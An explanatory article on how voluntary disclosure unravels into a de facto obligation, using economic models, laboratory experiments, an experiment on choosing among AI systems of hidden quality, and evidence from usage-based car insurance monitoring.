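# How voluntary AI disclosure and monitoring become mandatory

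## Why people disclose when nobody makes them

Voluntary disclosure means releasing information when no law requires it. For example, a job applicant may attach exam results, a restaurant may post its hygiene score, or a borrower may show a lender three years of bank statements. Economists have studied why people do this since the late 1970s, and one of their main results is that optional disclosure can become close to a duty. People with good news publish it to stand out. Others then think worse of everyone who has published nothing, which gives those with the better news among the silent a reason to disclose too. Economists call this process unraveling. When it is complete, the law still leaves disclosure optional, but almost everyone would be worse off refusing. This is a de facto mandate, whereas a legal mandate is imposed by a statute, regulation or binding order.

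AI has added new settings where the process could operate. Companies that train the most capable AI models decide how much to publish about their safety tests. Some employers record staff at their computers to train AI systems, and AI assistants can do more for a user who lets them read her mail, files and accounts. In each case, one party has information it may decline to share, and another acts on the disclosure or the silence. Economists call the first party the sender and the second the receiver.

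### The crate of oranges

*Unraveling Privacy* (Peppet, 2011) retells the standard illustration, a crate of oranges, and credits it to *Disclosure Laws and Take-Over Bids* (Hart and Grossman, 1980). A seller offers a buyer a closed crate. Both know it holds at most 100 oranges, but only the seller knows the exact number. Opening the crate before the sale would spoil the fruit, so the buyer will count the oranges on delivery. The law punishes a seller who lies about the number but doesn't require her to state one.

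Suppose the seller's crate holds 100, the maximum. If she keeps quiet, the buyer will allow for a smaller number and pay less, so she does better by stating it. The buyer can work this out, so he knows that a crate without a stated number holds 99 at most. A seller with 99 then states her number too, because silence would group her with everyone who has fewer. The same reasoning applies to a seller with 98, and so on down. Only the seller with the emptiest crate has nothing to gain from speaking, and the buyer correctly guesses what she has.

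Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, showed that even a seller with no competitors will disclose everything. He chose a seller who will never meet the customer again, since such a seller has the greatest incentive to mislead, and let her make vague statements as long as they are true. If she announces that a box holds "at least six" apples, the buyer concludes that it holds exactly six, because with seven she would have said "at least seven" and charged more. Buyers assume the worst quality consistent with what they hear, so a seller who expects this tells them everything.

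Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proved the result for a salesman who has several pieces of data about his product and may report or conceal any of them, but may not misreport them. The salesman can always report exactly what he knows, so he will be vague only if vagueness leaves the buyer at least as optimistic as the facts would. But the buyer's beliefs must be right on average, so if vagueness makes him too optimistic about some products, it must make him too pessimistic about others, and the salesmen with those other products would have reported the facts. Salesmen therefore gain nothing by being vague, and the buyer ends up with all the information that matters to the purchase. Milgrom describes the buyer's attitude as "extreme skepticism". He also noticed a second possible outcome, in which the buyer ignores every report and the salesman therefore says nothing useful, but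 he set it aside because it requires a buyer to disregard precise information relevant to his decision.

Suppose senders' quality scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and receivers pay each sender the quality they expect. If nobody discloses, everyone receives 50. Senders above 50 then have a reason to disclose, and once they do, the average score among the silent falls to 25. Senders above 25 then have a reason to disclose, which cuts the average to 12.5. After seven rounds, only senders with scores below 1 are still silent.

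The rounds only help explain the argument, since senders who foresee the outcome can go straight to it. Smith's Stanford lecture slides, *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, give the argument without rounds. If silence earned a payment P above the minimum, only senders with scores of P or less would stay silent. Their average score would be below P, so receivers would be overpaying, and therefore no payment above the minimum can last.

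Nobody's quality has changed, and the average payment is still 50. Senders above 50 have gained what senders below 50 have lost. The cost of silence is the difference between what a sender gets by disclosing and what she gets by staying silent. For a sender with a score of 50, it has risen from 0 to 50.

### What the argument needs

Most markets fall short of full disclosure. *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010), a survey of the field, begins its discussion of theory with the question of why unraveling does not lead sellers to disclose. Most answers start from the conditions that the unraveling argument requires. The receiver must be able to check a disclosure, know that the sender has the information, and suspect the worst when the sender stays silent. Disclosure must also cost little, and everyone must agree on what counts as good.

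The first condition is that others can check the claim, because a claim that anyone can make, true or not, doesn't distinguish good sellers from bad ones. Economists call a disclosure verifiable when the sender can withhold it but cannot falsify it. Grossman's examples are a diamond's weight, which a third party can measure, and a doctor's boast that he is the best ulcer doctor in the world, which nobody can test. Grossman also found that a warranty can partly substitute for verification. A carmaker may be unable to prove how well it built a car, but it can promise to pay if the car breaks down, and buyers will be suspicious of a maker that offers less than a full warranty.

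The other conditions can fail partially. On the scale from 0 to 100, we can calculate how much silence each failure causes by finding the score T at which a sender is indifferent between disclosing and staying silent. Everyone below T stays silent.

Suppose first that disclosure costs 10. The silent senders have scores between 0 and T, so receivers pay them T/2. A sender with score T who discloses keeps T − 10. Hence

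T − 10 = T/2, so T = 20.

A fifth of senders stay silent, and each of them receives 10. Jovanovic (1982), in *Truthful Disclosure of Information*, and the accounting scholar Robert Verrecchia (1983) introduced models of this kind. In Smith's general version, a sender discloses only if her score minus the cost is at least the average score of those who stay silent. On this scale, a cost of 50 or more stops all disclosure.

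When disclosure costs 10, four fifths of senders disclose and the average payment is still 50, so senders keep an average of 42. A sender with a score of 55 discloses and keeps 45, less than the 50 she would have had if everyone had stayed silent. Only senders with scores above 60 do better than they would have under universal silence, but none of those above 20 can gain by stopping alone. Jovanovic concluded that markets produce more disclosure than is good for society, and that a government should if anything subsidize sales without disclosure. He found no support for making disclosure mandatory. He warned that these results seem to depend on special features of his model, above all the assumption that nobody can misrepresent quality.

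Even when disclosure carries no fee, it can hurt a firm because rivals may read it too. Smith's slides distinguish good news that discourages competitors, such as a private technical advance, from good news that attracts them, such as strong demand for a product that any of them could make. When good news attracts competitors, a firm with excellent news has the most to lose by publishing it. Smith cites a 1990 model by Alfred Wagenhofer in which firms disclose only middling values, so a receiver who took silence as proof of poor quality would sometimes be wrong. A dislike of being watched works like a fee. Someone who would pay 10 to keep a respectable record private will still disclose it if her score is above 20.

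Next, let disclosure be free but let only 75% of senders have the information, and let nobody be able to prove that she lacks it. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, wanted to explain why managers sit on information that would move their share price without altering the firm's future earnings. One explanation, which Smith sets out, is that investors cannot tell a manager who is hiding bad news from a manager who has no news. On the scale from 0 to 100, senders without the information have an average score of 50, and informed senders who keep quiet have an average of T/2. Receivers pay the average of this mixture, and the sender at T is indifferent:

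T = (0.25 × 50 + 0.75 × T/100 × T/2) / (0.25 + 0.75 × T/100), so T = 33⅓.

Half of all senders are silent at this point. Half of them have nothing to disclose, and the other half are informed senders with scores below 33. All the silent senders receive 33. The informed ones do better than they would under full disclosure. The uninformed ones, whose average score is 50, lose about 17 points because they cannot prove their ignorance.

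The result depends on the share of senders who have no information to disclose. If that share is p, the formula simplifies to T = 100√p / (1 + √p). When 90% of senders have nothing to disclose, a silent sender still receives almost 49, and the average person loses almost nothing by refusing. When only 1% have nothing to disclose, a silent sender receives 9. The penalty for refusing therefore grows as receivers come to assume that everybody has a record, even for a person who has refused from the start and whose conduct has not changed. In Peppet's example from the low-penalty end of this range, restaurants did not typically publish their health reports until the law required it, because customers did not seem to realize that restaurants had them.

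Now let everyone have the information again, and let a third of receivers be naive, meaning that they treat a silent sender as average instead of suspecting the worst. Naive receivers pay 50 for silence and the others pay T/2. A sender who does not know which kind she will meet is indifferent when

T = ⅓ × 50 + ⅔ × T/2, so T = 25.

Experiments can measure how common naive receivers are. Even if all receivers were naive, senders above 50 would disclose because they would gain directly, but disclosure would spread no further. Obstacles also combine. With a third of receivers naive and a disclosure cost of 10, the equation becomes T − 10 = ⅓ × 50 + ⅔ × T/2, and T rises to 40.

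The assumption that receivers agree about what is good is easy to overlook in the oranges example, because more oranges are obviously better. Hotz and Xiao (2006), in *Strategic Information Disclosure*, showed that when products have several attributes and consumers value them differently, some patterns of taste can lead a firm to withhold its quality, whether high or low, even when disclosure is free. In an extreme case on the same scale, half of receivers want a high score and pay an amount equal to the score, while the other half want a low score and pay 100 minus the score. A sender who cannot choose whom she deals with expects 50 whether or not she discloses, whatever her score, so no sender has a reason to start disclosing.

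Receivers also have limited time to read. Milgrom modeled a salesman who has many pieces of data and a buyer who can take in only a few. The salesman reports the most favorable ones. The buyer expects this and assumes that everything left out is no better than the worst item he was shown. He is not fooled, but he does not learn the rest either, so selective reporting can persist even when buyers are thoroughly suspicious.

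### Peppet on privacy

Economists built the theory for goods and securities, and Peppet, a law professor at the University of Colorado, applied it to personal information. He opens with a 1998 remark by Richard Posner, a US federal judge and a leading figure in the economic analysis of law. Posner found it hard to see how society could avoid people "voluntarily" surrendering their privacy, "making the legal protection of privacy futile". He reasoned that people who are above average in any valued trait have an incentive to show it, so discrediting facts about the others will come out even if the law protects those facts. He allowed two exceptions, where disclosure is burdensome for some reason other than the wish to conceal, or where the signal is easy to fake.

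Peppet criticizes the idea of privacy as control over one's own information, which he describes as the dominant American definition. He found that most reform proposals would give individuals more control, whether through property rights in data, new grounds for lawsuits or stricter rules on consent. He thinks control has some value but does not protect a person once others can ask to see what she controls. An insurer cannot obtain a verified health record from a customer who has no access to one. If she gains access and the sole right to share the record, the insurer can offer her a discount for sharing it. She can still legally refuse, but the insurer can then draw conclusions that count against her. Better consent forms do not solve this, because even a fully informed person may disclose to avoid suspicion.

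One of Peppet's examples came from a student who learned that another woman was telling employers in interviews that she did not want children in the next five years. Although no employer had asked, the other candidates now had to consider whether their own silence would look like an answer. The woman had chosen to speak, but her choice put pressure on people who had agreed to nothing. Peppet uses the case to argue that a disclosure can do harm even when it is voluntary, an idea he calls relatively radical.

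Peppet thought two technical changes had made the problem a practical one. Cheap sensors could record how people drove, slept or exercised, and digital links to banks, employers, hospitals and courts could let them prove facts they could previously only assert. Until then, he argued, firms had mostly sorted people by collecting scattered data about them, because that cost less than getting verified facts from the people themselves. He imagined a single file of all a person's verified records, which that person could share at will, and called it the "personal prospectus".

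Peppet then reviewed the known limits of unraveling and judged that most would do little to protect privacy. One limit is the cost of disclosure, for which he cited Gregory Lewis's study of used cars on eBay. Photographs are cheap to post and buyers can compare them with the car, so sellers post them, and buyers are suspicious when one is missing. Sellers withhold information that costs more to convey. Peppet expected the cost of proving personal facts to fall, though unevenly, because someone has to pay for the databases used to verify them.

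Peppet was more dismissive of claims of ignorance, and his argument here is weaker. He writes that an insurer knows its customers know how much junk food they eat, so nobody can plausibly plead ignorance. But in Dye's kind of model, the sender must also have something she can show. Smith likewise notes that a silent manager may be informed but have no credible way to convey what he knows. A person who has never worn a monitor knows her habits but has no proof of them. While such people are common, an insurer can infer little about a person from her refusal to share data. Peppet's conclusion therefore holds when nearly everyone has a record, but it describes the early years of a new device less well.

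Receivers may also fail to draw the inference, or not know how far to take it. Alan Mathios studied salad dressings before and after a 1990 US law made nutrition labels compulsory. While labels were voluntary, low-fat dressings consistently carried them and fattier ones did not. Mathios thought fattier dressings could go unlabeled because fat content has no obvious upper limit, so shoppers could not tell whether an unlabeled dressing was somewhat fattier than the labeled ones or very much fattier. Peppet doubted that this uncertainty would protect individuals who withhold information from insurers. Insurers employ people to draw such inferences, and they often look for good behavior, where the worst case is having none. He also noted that if firms draw these inferences well and consumers do not, firms can unravel consumers' privacy while consumers fail to force firms to disclose.

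Finally, norms can let people withhold information without being judged for it. Posner's example is that attractive people do not go naked to prove it, and nobody thinks worse of those who wear clothes. Peppet adds a study of roughly 3,000 applicants to US colleges that had made SAT scores optional. The highest scorers sent their scores, but in the middle range women and African-American applicants more often withheld reasonable scores. The researchers suggested that these groups had come to see the test as unfair. Peppet accepts that such a norm can hold, but thinks norms are better at protecting gossip and nudity than information with a market value.

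The law professor Frank Pasquale reviewed Peppet's article in 2012 for Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship. He read it as arguing that the final effect would differ little from letting employers and officials demand the data outright. Among other things, he suggested lowering the stakes, since health privacy, for instance, matters less where insurers cannot turn anyone away. Peppet considered rules that forbid receivers to ask for information, senders to disclose it, or receivers to use it, and preferred the last. He expected resistance from other consumers as well as from firms, because people with good records lose money when they cannot use them. He also took seriously the objection that a dangerous driver has no right to a subsidy from careful drivers. The theory of unraveling predicts who will disclose, so it cannot settle whether people with poor records deserve the better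 terms that secrecy gave them.

In 2011 this was largely a forecast. Peppet could cite programs in which some people disclosed information in return for a reward, but he had only a theory about what would happen to everyone else.

### Four routes from choice to obligation

Even when a large majority discloses, unraveling may not be the cause. Unraveling, in which people disclose because receivers suspect those who stay silent, is one of at least four ways a choice can disappear, and the remedy for one may do nothing about another. A rule against using the information may help with unraveling, but it will not help if a statute requires the disclosure.

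If people disclose because of what receivers infer from silence, as described so far, several patterns should appear. Senders with the best information should disclose first, followed by those with steadily less favorable information. Receivers should treat the remaining refusers worse as their number shrinks, even though the refusers themselves haven't changed. Receivers should also treat all refusers alike, because they cannot tell them apart. The most direct test is to vary what receivers know. A receiver who cannot tell whether a silent sender has a record should penalize her less than one who knows that she has it. If the penalty is the same in both cases, suspicion is not the cause.

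Data externalities work differently from unraveling. One person's disclosure changes what others can infer about, or demand from, somebody else. A woman who publishes her genetic test reveals something about her sister, who may have refused every test she was offered. Randal Picker wrote of "privacy externalities" in 2009, but according to Peppet he used the term for the person whose revelation starts an unraveling. The distinction is useful because a receiver who has data about the sister need not read anything into her refusal. The signs of a data externality are therefore different too. Predictions about people who disclosed nothing become more accurate as others disclose more, and receivers treat refusers differently from one another according to their actual traits. A refuser with low genetic risk could even benefit. Where the externality affects demands, the sign is an arrangement that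 works only if everyone takes part, such as a system that records a whole room and cannot leave one person out. The last refuser then faces pressure because she inconveniences others, whether or not they think she is hiding something.

A receiver can also attach a benefit or a threat to disclosure itself. A firm may pay for data regardless of what the data show, or an official may hint that a license depends on cooperation. Participation should then jump when the offer or threat appears, grow with its size, and fall when it ends, among senders with poor records as well as good ones. Such incentives are easier to document than suspicion because their terms are often in writing, although a threat made in private leaves less evidence.

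A reward for disclosure also makes receivers think worse of those who stay silent. On the scale from 0 to 100, with a disclosure cost of 10, senders below 20 stay silent and receive 10. Suppose a receiver pays a bonus of 5 to anyone who discloses. If silence still earned 10, only senders with scores between 15 and 20 would now come forward. But their disclosure lowers the average among those who remain silent, so silence earns less and more senders disclose, until the threshold falls to 10. The bonus directly accounts for half of the drop from 20 to 10, and the worse reading of silence accounts for the other half. Researchers who compared participation before and after the bonus would attribute the whole change to the money. To separate the two effects, they would have to track how receivers treated the people who still refused.

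One of Peppet's cases combines several routes to disclosure. Around 2010, a company called Global Rainmakers was installing iris scanners across León, Mexico, to control access to banks, medical centers, public transport and cash machines. Convicted criminals had to enroll, and the company expected others to volunteer for the convenience. Its development chief, Jeff Carter, expected suspicion to bring in the rest: "When you get masses of people opting-in, opting out does not help." Staying out, he added, would put more of a flag on a person than joining. Carter was describing a product he wanted to sell, and his forecast is not evidence that suspicion made anyone enroll. Enrollment figures alone could not show that either. One would need to know whether banks and shops in León treated people without a scan worse while there were still other ways to get in.

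Legislation is the easiest route to recognize because the obligation has a text, a date and a penalty. Its effect is harder to measure. The natural method is to compare senders the law covers with similar senders it does not, before and after it takes effect. If nearly all the covered senders were already disclosing, the law will hardly change the total, and its effect will appear among the holdouts. For salad dressings, the holdouts were the fattiest products. A law also binds senders who disclosed willingly, who could stop under a de facto mandate once receivers lost interest or enough other senders stopped too, but must now continue until the law is repealed.

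## Experiments on how people read silence

The assumption that receivers suspect the worst when a sender stays silent is hard to test in ordinary markets. If a restaurant does not post its hygiene grade, an observer cannot tell whether its diners failed to notice, noticed but did not take it as a bad sign, or suspected a bad grade and came for the food anyway. In a laboratory, the experimenter knows what the silent sender is hiding and can compare it with what the receiver guesses.

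### A guessing game

Jin, Luca and Martin (2015), in *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?*, ran this test with 324 people, most of them undergraduates, at a Harvard Business School laboratory. In each of 45 rounds, a computer paired participants anonymously and showed one of them, the sender, a secret number from 1 to 5, each equally likely. The sender could report the number or skip, but could not lie or be vague. The receiver then guessed the number, in steps of a half. Receivers earned more the closer their guess was to the number, while senders earned more the higher the guess, whatever the number was. Everyone knew these rules, so a receiver who got no number knew that the sender had chosen to skip.

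In theory, every sender with a 2 or higher should report, and receivers should guess 1 when a sender reports nothing. Senders with a 4 or 5 reported about 95% of the time, and those with a 3 about 81%. But senders with a 2 reported only 44.5% of the time, and those with a 1 reported 11% of the time.

Senders had reason to expect receivers to guess too high. In the sessions without feedback between rounds, the hidden numbers averaged 1.77, while receivers' guesses averaged 2.26. A naive receiver, who read nothing into silence, would have guessed 3, the average of all five numbers. If every receiver had guessed either 3 or 1.77, two fifths of them would have to be naive to produce this result. That fraction measures the size of the error rather than the number of naive receivers, since a receiver can be suspicious but still guess too high. In the earlier calculation on the scale from 0 to 100,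 a third of receivers being naive was enough to keep a quarter of senders silent.

After the 45 rounds, Jin and colleagues asked participants what they thought the others had done. Senders' beliefs about receivers were accurate on average. Receivers knew that almost nobody reported a 1, but in the sessions without feedback they thought about 27% of senders with a 2 had reported it, when 42% had. They understood that silence was a bad sign but underestimated how bad, because they thought too many of the blank screens came from senders with a 2 or a 3.

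Carelessness over small sums doesn't seem to explain the error. In an extra round at ten times the usual pay, receivers lost about 9% of what they could have earned, compared with 10.5% before, a difference that was not statistically significant. Alternating between the two roles didn't help either. Many people who hid low numbers as senders didn't suspect others of doing the same when they were receivers. The error also appeared among 84 other people who played with ten numbers instead of five. Their hidden numbers averaged 2.6, but receivers guessed 3.4 on average.

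Receivers also guessed too high when senders reported a low number. In the sessions without feedback, they guessed 2.22 on average after a reported 2, even though guessing exactly 2 would have paid them more. Jin and colleagues think some receivers wanted to compensate senders for reporting a low number. A sender with a 2 therefore gained very little by hiding it, while a sender with a 1 gained much more because receivers guessed only about 1.4 when she reported it.

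### What feedback changed

For 90 of the participants, the computer revealed the secret number after every round, along with the receiver's guess and the participant's own payoff. These receivers learned to guess more accurately, and in the last 15 rounds their average guess after silence was 1.50, when the hidden numbers averaged 1.46. In the two sets of sessions without feedback, receivers were still guessing about 2.1 and 2.2 when the hidden numbers averaged about 1.7 and 1.6. Receivers who saw that they had guessed too high lowered their next guess, and more senders with a 2 began to report it.

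With feedback, behavior came close to full unraveling, but in the last five rounds a third of the senders with a 2 still kept quiet, and receivers guessed an average of 1.43 instead of 1. Jin and colleagues nevertheless conclude that behavior converged to full unraveling.

General statistics had no such effect. After round 45, participants in the sessions with alternating roles saw how often senders in their session had reported each number, and then played five more rounds. Among those who had played without feedback, the average guess after silence went from 2.13 in the five rounds before they saw the figures to 2.17 in the five rounds after. Among those who had played with feedback, it went from 1.43 to 1.61. Neither change was statistically significant. This is discouraging for a regulator or consumer group that hopes to make buyers more suspicious by publishing disclosure rates.

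How much feedback buyers get depends on the product. They soon find out whether a T-shirt holds its color, but may never find out how clean a restaurant's kitchen was, and few people buy enough houses to learn from their mistakes. Firms often get more feedback. An insurer that handles thousands of claims can learn how its silent customers turn out, which supports Peppet's view that firms will draw inferences about consumers that consumers fail to draw about firms.

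The results of some earlier experiments came closer to what the theory predicts. Jin and colleagues cite 1989 work by Forsythe, Isaac and Palfrey, in which buyers bid against each other in auctions and both the prices and the quality of undisclosed items unraveled. But auctions introduce their own biases, so it is hard to know how much of that result came from suspicion.

People can also disclose less than theory predicts when the receiver makes no mistakes. Benndorf, Kübler and Normann (2015) created a laboratory labor market in which workers could pay to reveal their productivity. A computer played the employer and followed a fixed strategy, so, as Jin and colleagues point out, it could not make errors of inference. Workers still revealed their productivity less often than predicted, and even less often when the experimenters presented the private information as being about health. Some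 workers may not have foreseen how other people's disclosures would lower the wage of those who stayed silent, and the drop in the health version suggests that some were reluctant to reveal personal facts even when they would have earned more by doing so.

### Films and salad dressing

Evidence from real markets supports the result of the guessing game, though less clearly. Brown, Camerer and Lovallo found that studios tend to withhold their weaker films from critics until release, and that moviegoers do not fully account for this.

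In the salad dressing market that Mathios studied, the fattiest products lost market share once the law required them to carry labels. If shoppers had assumed the worst about every unlabeled bottle, a label could not have made them think less of it. But the loss does not prove that shoppers were naive, because they may have judged the unlabeled dressings correctly on average. In that case, labels would hurt the fattiest dressings and help the less fatty ones.

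Mathios explains the missing labels by saying that fat has no obvious upper limit, and a comparison with a vitamin shows why that matters. Suppose a shopper assumes that any unlabeled product contains 10 milligrams of the vitamin. Producers whose products contain more than that will label them and the rest won't, so the unlabeled products contain less than she assumed. She lowers her estimate, more producers label, and the process continues until she assumes zero. She then can't be overestimating any product, and she can reach that assumption without knowing anything about the market.

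Suppose a shopper assumes that any unlabeled dressing contains 10 grams of fat per serving. Producers whose dressings contain less will label them, so the unlabeled ones contain more than 10. If she raises her estimate to 15, producers with 12 or 14 grams will label too, and the remaining dressings contain more than 15. Any figure she chooses is too low, and she has no natural place to stop, so a producer of a very fatty dressing can hope that shoppers will settle on a figure below its actual fat content.

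Fat does have an upper limit, because no dressing can be fattier than pure oil. If shoppers assumed that every unlabeled bottle was pure oil, the unraveling argument would work as it does for oranges. The explanation therefore depends on the worst case shoppers have in mind, which takes some knowledge to work out for a harmful quality but is obviously zero for a good one.

### Two reasons to refuse

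A lenient reading of silence can also be correct, because people with nothing to hide may refuse too. Lin (2021), in *Valuing Intrinsic and Instrumental Preferences for Privacy*, separated two motives for withholding data. The intrinsic preference is a dislike of being watched, whatever the data show. The instrumental preference comes from the fear of losing money or opportunities because of what they show. In Lin's model, people share when the payment is greater than their dislike of sharing plus the loss they expect from being known. Someone with a good record expects to gain from being known, so the instrumental preference is a reason to share.

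When people refuse to share data, researchers normally can't see either the data or the motive for refusing. Lin avoided this problem by collecting the data before asking permission to pass them on. Her final sample was 2,583 members of an online survey panel. They first answered questions about themselves, including their income, their children and their plans to buy digital devices. They then learned that a smartwatch company wanted the answers, and they could choose item by item what to share. The company was fictitious, so no participant had dealt with it before.

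For some participants, each item they shared raised their chance of winning a gift card by one percentage point, whatever the answer. Their refusals therefore reflected only a dislike of sharing. For others, the reward also rose if the shared answers showed a high income or plans to buy. Comparing the two groups showed how much the decision to share also depended on how the answers would affect the reward.

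Most people's dislike of sharing was modest, but it varied widely. Lin estimated that the average participant would want $0.14 to share her gender, $1.87 for her income and $2.37 for information about her children. To get 97.5% of people to share their income, a company would have to pay each person $3.82.

When the reward depended on the answers, people who planned to buy a device were somewhat overrepresented among those who shared their plans, as the theory of unraveling predicts, though the result narrowly missed statistical significance. For income, the shared data did not differ significantly from the true distribution. Richer participants gained more by sharing their income but also disliked sharing it more, and these effects roughly canceled out. In Lin's simulations, a company that treated every refusal as a sign of low income greatly overestimated the number of poor customers. However,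 the link between wealth and dislike of sharing was weak, and elsewhere Lin describes people who strongly dislike sharing as less wealthy.

The previous section treated the dislike of being watched as a fee that is the same for everyone. Suppose instead that, on the same scale from 0 to 100, a quarter of senders refuse to disclose on principle, whatever their score, and the others disclose whenever that gets them a higher rating than silence. Receivers cannot tell the two kinds of silence apart. If those who refuse on principle have an average score of 50, receivers rate silence at 33, as in Dye's case, where a quarter of senders had nothing to disclose. The rating rises to 47 if their average is 80 and falls to 16 if it is 20. Receivers therefore need to know both how many senders refuse on principle and what their average score is.

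Lin also simulated a smartwatch seller that sets a separate price for each customer. With complete data, the best prices averaged $199. When the seller ignored the fact that some customers had refused to share data, its prices averaged $179, and when it took refusals into account, they averaged $194. Yet its losses compared with having complete data barely changed, falling from $2,441 to $2,384 per thousand customers, which is well within the margin of error. Refusers still paid more on average. The seller could infer something about them as a group from their refusals, but little about any one of them, because they differed so much from each other.

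Which motive matters more depends on how much is at stake. In the pricing simulation, Lin put the financial motive at $20 to $50 for each decision to share, far more than the average dislike of sharing any item in her experiment. When that much depends on the data, few people will refuse out of dislike alone, so a company can again learn something from silence. Lin's participants understood how the rewards worked, but her estimates of what they expected the company to assume about people who refused were too imprecise to show whether they feared looking suspicious.

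### Choosing among AI systems of hidden quality

The quality of AI products is also hidden from buyers. Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026), in *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market*, asked 330 people to make 30 decisions each, ten on whether a skin image showed cancer, ten on whether to approve a loan, and ten on whether a hotel review was fake. Participants could make each decision themselves or delegate it to one of ten simulated AI systems. Good systems were right 90% of the time and bad ones 15%. Depending on the group, three, six or nine of the ten systems were bad, and the experimenters did not tell participants how many.

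Some groups saw only the systems' names. Others also saw an accuracy score from earlier testing. This was a partial disclosure because a third of the bad systems scored about 90%, as the good ones did. The other bad systems scored about 65%, so a low score always identified a bad system. A final group of 30 people, for whom nine out of ten systems were bad, also saw the quality of each system's training data, which exposed every bad system.

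The experimenters expected people working alone to be right about 55% of the time. The middle columns below are calculated from the experiment's settings, and the last column shows the measured gain in earnings over ten decisions, at 30 coins per right answer.

| Bad systems out of ten | Accuracy of a system chosen at random | Accuracy of a system chosen for its high score | Coins gained when scores were shown |
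|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 68% | 81% | 36 |
| 6 | 45% | 65% | 24 |
| 9 | 23% | 34% | 8 (not significant) |

With six bad systems, the scores made delegation worthwhile. Participants who saw them delegated about as often as those who saw only names, but chose better systems. With nine bad systems, even a high-scoring system was usually bad, and participants would have done better working alone.

Full disclosure raised earnings by 91 coins per ten decisions compared with showing only names. Participants delegated only 57.7% of their decisions, although they could always identify a system that was right 90% of the time. Delegating so little cost them an average of 147 coins over the whole experiment. Erlei and colleagues suggest overconfidence, a wish to stay in control and lingering distrust of AI as possible reasons.

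Participants also misjudged the market as a whole. They overestimated the number of bad systems when there were few and underestimated it when there were many. Their estimates barely improved, even though they learned after each decision whether the answer was right. Receivers in the guessing game learned more from feedback, perhaps because they saw the hidden number itself. A single right or wrong answer is weaker evidence of a system's quality, and here the pool of systems changed after every decision.

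The experimenters decided what to disclose, so no seller chose silence and the study does not test how buyers interpret it. Its results apply more directly to how buyers use the information they get. AI developers publish much of that information in system cards, which describe a model's capabilities, tests and safeguards. The experiment suggests that an incomplete card can still help buyers choose if it includes the bad scores. Two thirds of the bad systems in the experiment displayed a score that revealed they were bad. A developer writing its own card could omit such a score, and buyers would then have to notice the omission and hold it against the model. The guessing game suggests that many buyers would not be suspicious enough, at least until they had repeatedly seen how models with missing scores performed.

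## Driver monitoring in US car insurance

Many US car insurers offer a discount to customers who let them record how they drive. A device plugged into the car, or an app on the driver's phone, records habits such as speeding, hard braking and driving at night. The recording may last only a few months, and the insurer then uses the results to set premiums. The industry calls such policies usage-based insurance, and customers can decline them.

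Insurers can test Peppet's forecast about people who refuse monitoring, because they know who joined, what each customer paid and how many claims each later made. *Buying Data from Consumers* (Jin and Vasserman, 2021) uses a large, unnamed insurer's records of more than a million customers in 22 states from 2012 to 2016, when the insurer introduced monitoring. For 283,000 customers in three Midwestern states, the researchers also found what the insurer's five largest rivals would have charged the same person on the same day. (Yizhou Jin is a different economist from the Jin of the guessing game.)

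### How the program worked

The insurer invited new customers to join the monitoring program just before it showed them its prices. It told them that it would track mileage, night driving, high speed and harsh braking, and gave the average and range of the later discounts. It did not explain how it would calculate a discount from a driving record. Those who agreed got an average of 4.6% off their first six-month premium, however they drove. They received a device in the mail and drove with it for 100 to 150 days, getting text messages, phone alerts and beeps about their mistakes. The insurer then scored them and adjusted their renewal price. The average adjustment was a discount of about 7%, though some drivers paid more. The adjustment continued at later renewals, after the monitoring had ended.

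Customers who refused to join the monitoring program paid the same base price as those who joined, and the insurer did not raise that price when it introduced the program. It also did not share the driving data with its rivals.

Between 10% and 20% of new customers completed the monitoring, depending on the state and the year. In the three Midwestern states, 15.3% of eligible customers did. Of the drivers who began, 27% did not finish. Nearly all of them left during a two-month grace period, when the insurer told drivers what discount to expect and let them leave without penalty. They could therefore look at their own evidence before deciding whether to disclose it, as senders do in the theory. Jin and Vasserman count drivers who did not finish as refusers. These drivers' claims were only 4% below those of other refusers.

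### Safer drivers and safer driving

In the six months after monitoring ended, drivers who had completed it had 22% fewer claims on average than those who had refused it. The fifth with the best scores had 60% fewer claims than the refusers, but the fifth with the worst scores had 40% more. Under full unraveling, nobody with a worse record than the average refuser would disclose it. The worst-scoring drivers may have misjudged their own driving or joined for the initial discount.

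Monitored drivers could have fewer accidents because careful people join or because people drive more carefully when an insurer is watching. Jin and Vasserman separated these effects by comparing the same drivers during and after monitoring. Since claims can change over time for unrelated reasons, they subtracted the change among unmonitored drivers over the same period:

(monitored drivers' claims after − during) − (unmonitored drivers' claims after − during) = 0.009 claims per driver per half-year.

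Monitored drivers had 23% fewer claims during the monitored half-year than they would have had without monitoring. The devices ran for an average of 142 days, so monitoring for the full half-year would reduce claims by about 30%.

During the monitored half-year, drivers who agreed to monitoring made an average of 0.014 fewer claims each than comparable drivers who refused. Of that difference, 0.009 (64%) comes from people driving more safely while monitored, and 0.005 comes from safer drivers being more likely to join.

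The researchers had no claims data from before customers joined the insurer, so they could not check whether the two groups had been following the same trend. The groups' claims did move in parallel after monitoring ended. The 30% figure applies only to volunteers. Drivers who refused may be less able to change their habits, so compulsory monitoring might achieve less.

Monitoring moved money from risky drivers to safe ones and also prevented accidents. Jin and Vasserman estimate that the program was worth $13.30 per driver per year across the market. Customers gained $11.60 and the insurer $7.90, while rival insurers lost $6.20. Safer driving accounts for 64% of the total.

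### One driver's choice

Jin and Vasserman estimate that the average customer would have to gain $93 before agreeing to monitoring. Consider a new customer with that degree of reluctance who pays the average liability premium of $380 per half-year and expects the average discounts. The researchers' model assumes that she looks one year ahead:

| | Value to her |
|---|---|
| Initial discount, 4.6% of $380 | $17 |
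| Renewal discount, 7% of $380 | $27 |
| Reluctance to be monitored | −$93 |
| Net result of joining | −$49 |

She refuses. Careful driving would also lower her chance of a surcharge after an accident, but that is worth at most about $3 at her first renewal. To accept, she would have to expect a renewal discount of about 20%. A driver would expect that only if she thought she was much safer than her insurer believes.

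Jin and Vasserman inferred the $93 from how many people joined as the insurer varied the initial discount, after allowing for the money each person could expect to gain or lose. The figure therefore includes any other reason for refusing, such as a dislike of being watched, the effort of driving carefully, the bother of installing a device, or a misunderstanding of the program. Unlike Lin's experiment, it cannot isolate the dislike of sharing data.

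The $93 estimate of drivers' reluctance also assumes that they look only one year ahead. A customer who stayed for two years would save $97, slightly more than $93. If drivers think that far ahead, their reluctance must be greater than the estimate. How long it will keep people out depends on its cause. A phone app removes the bother of installing a device, but it doesn't help someone who dislikes being watched.

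### Why refusers did not pay more

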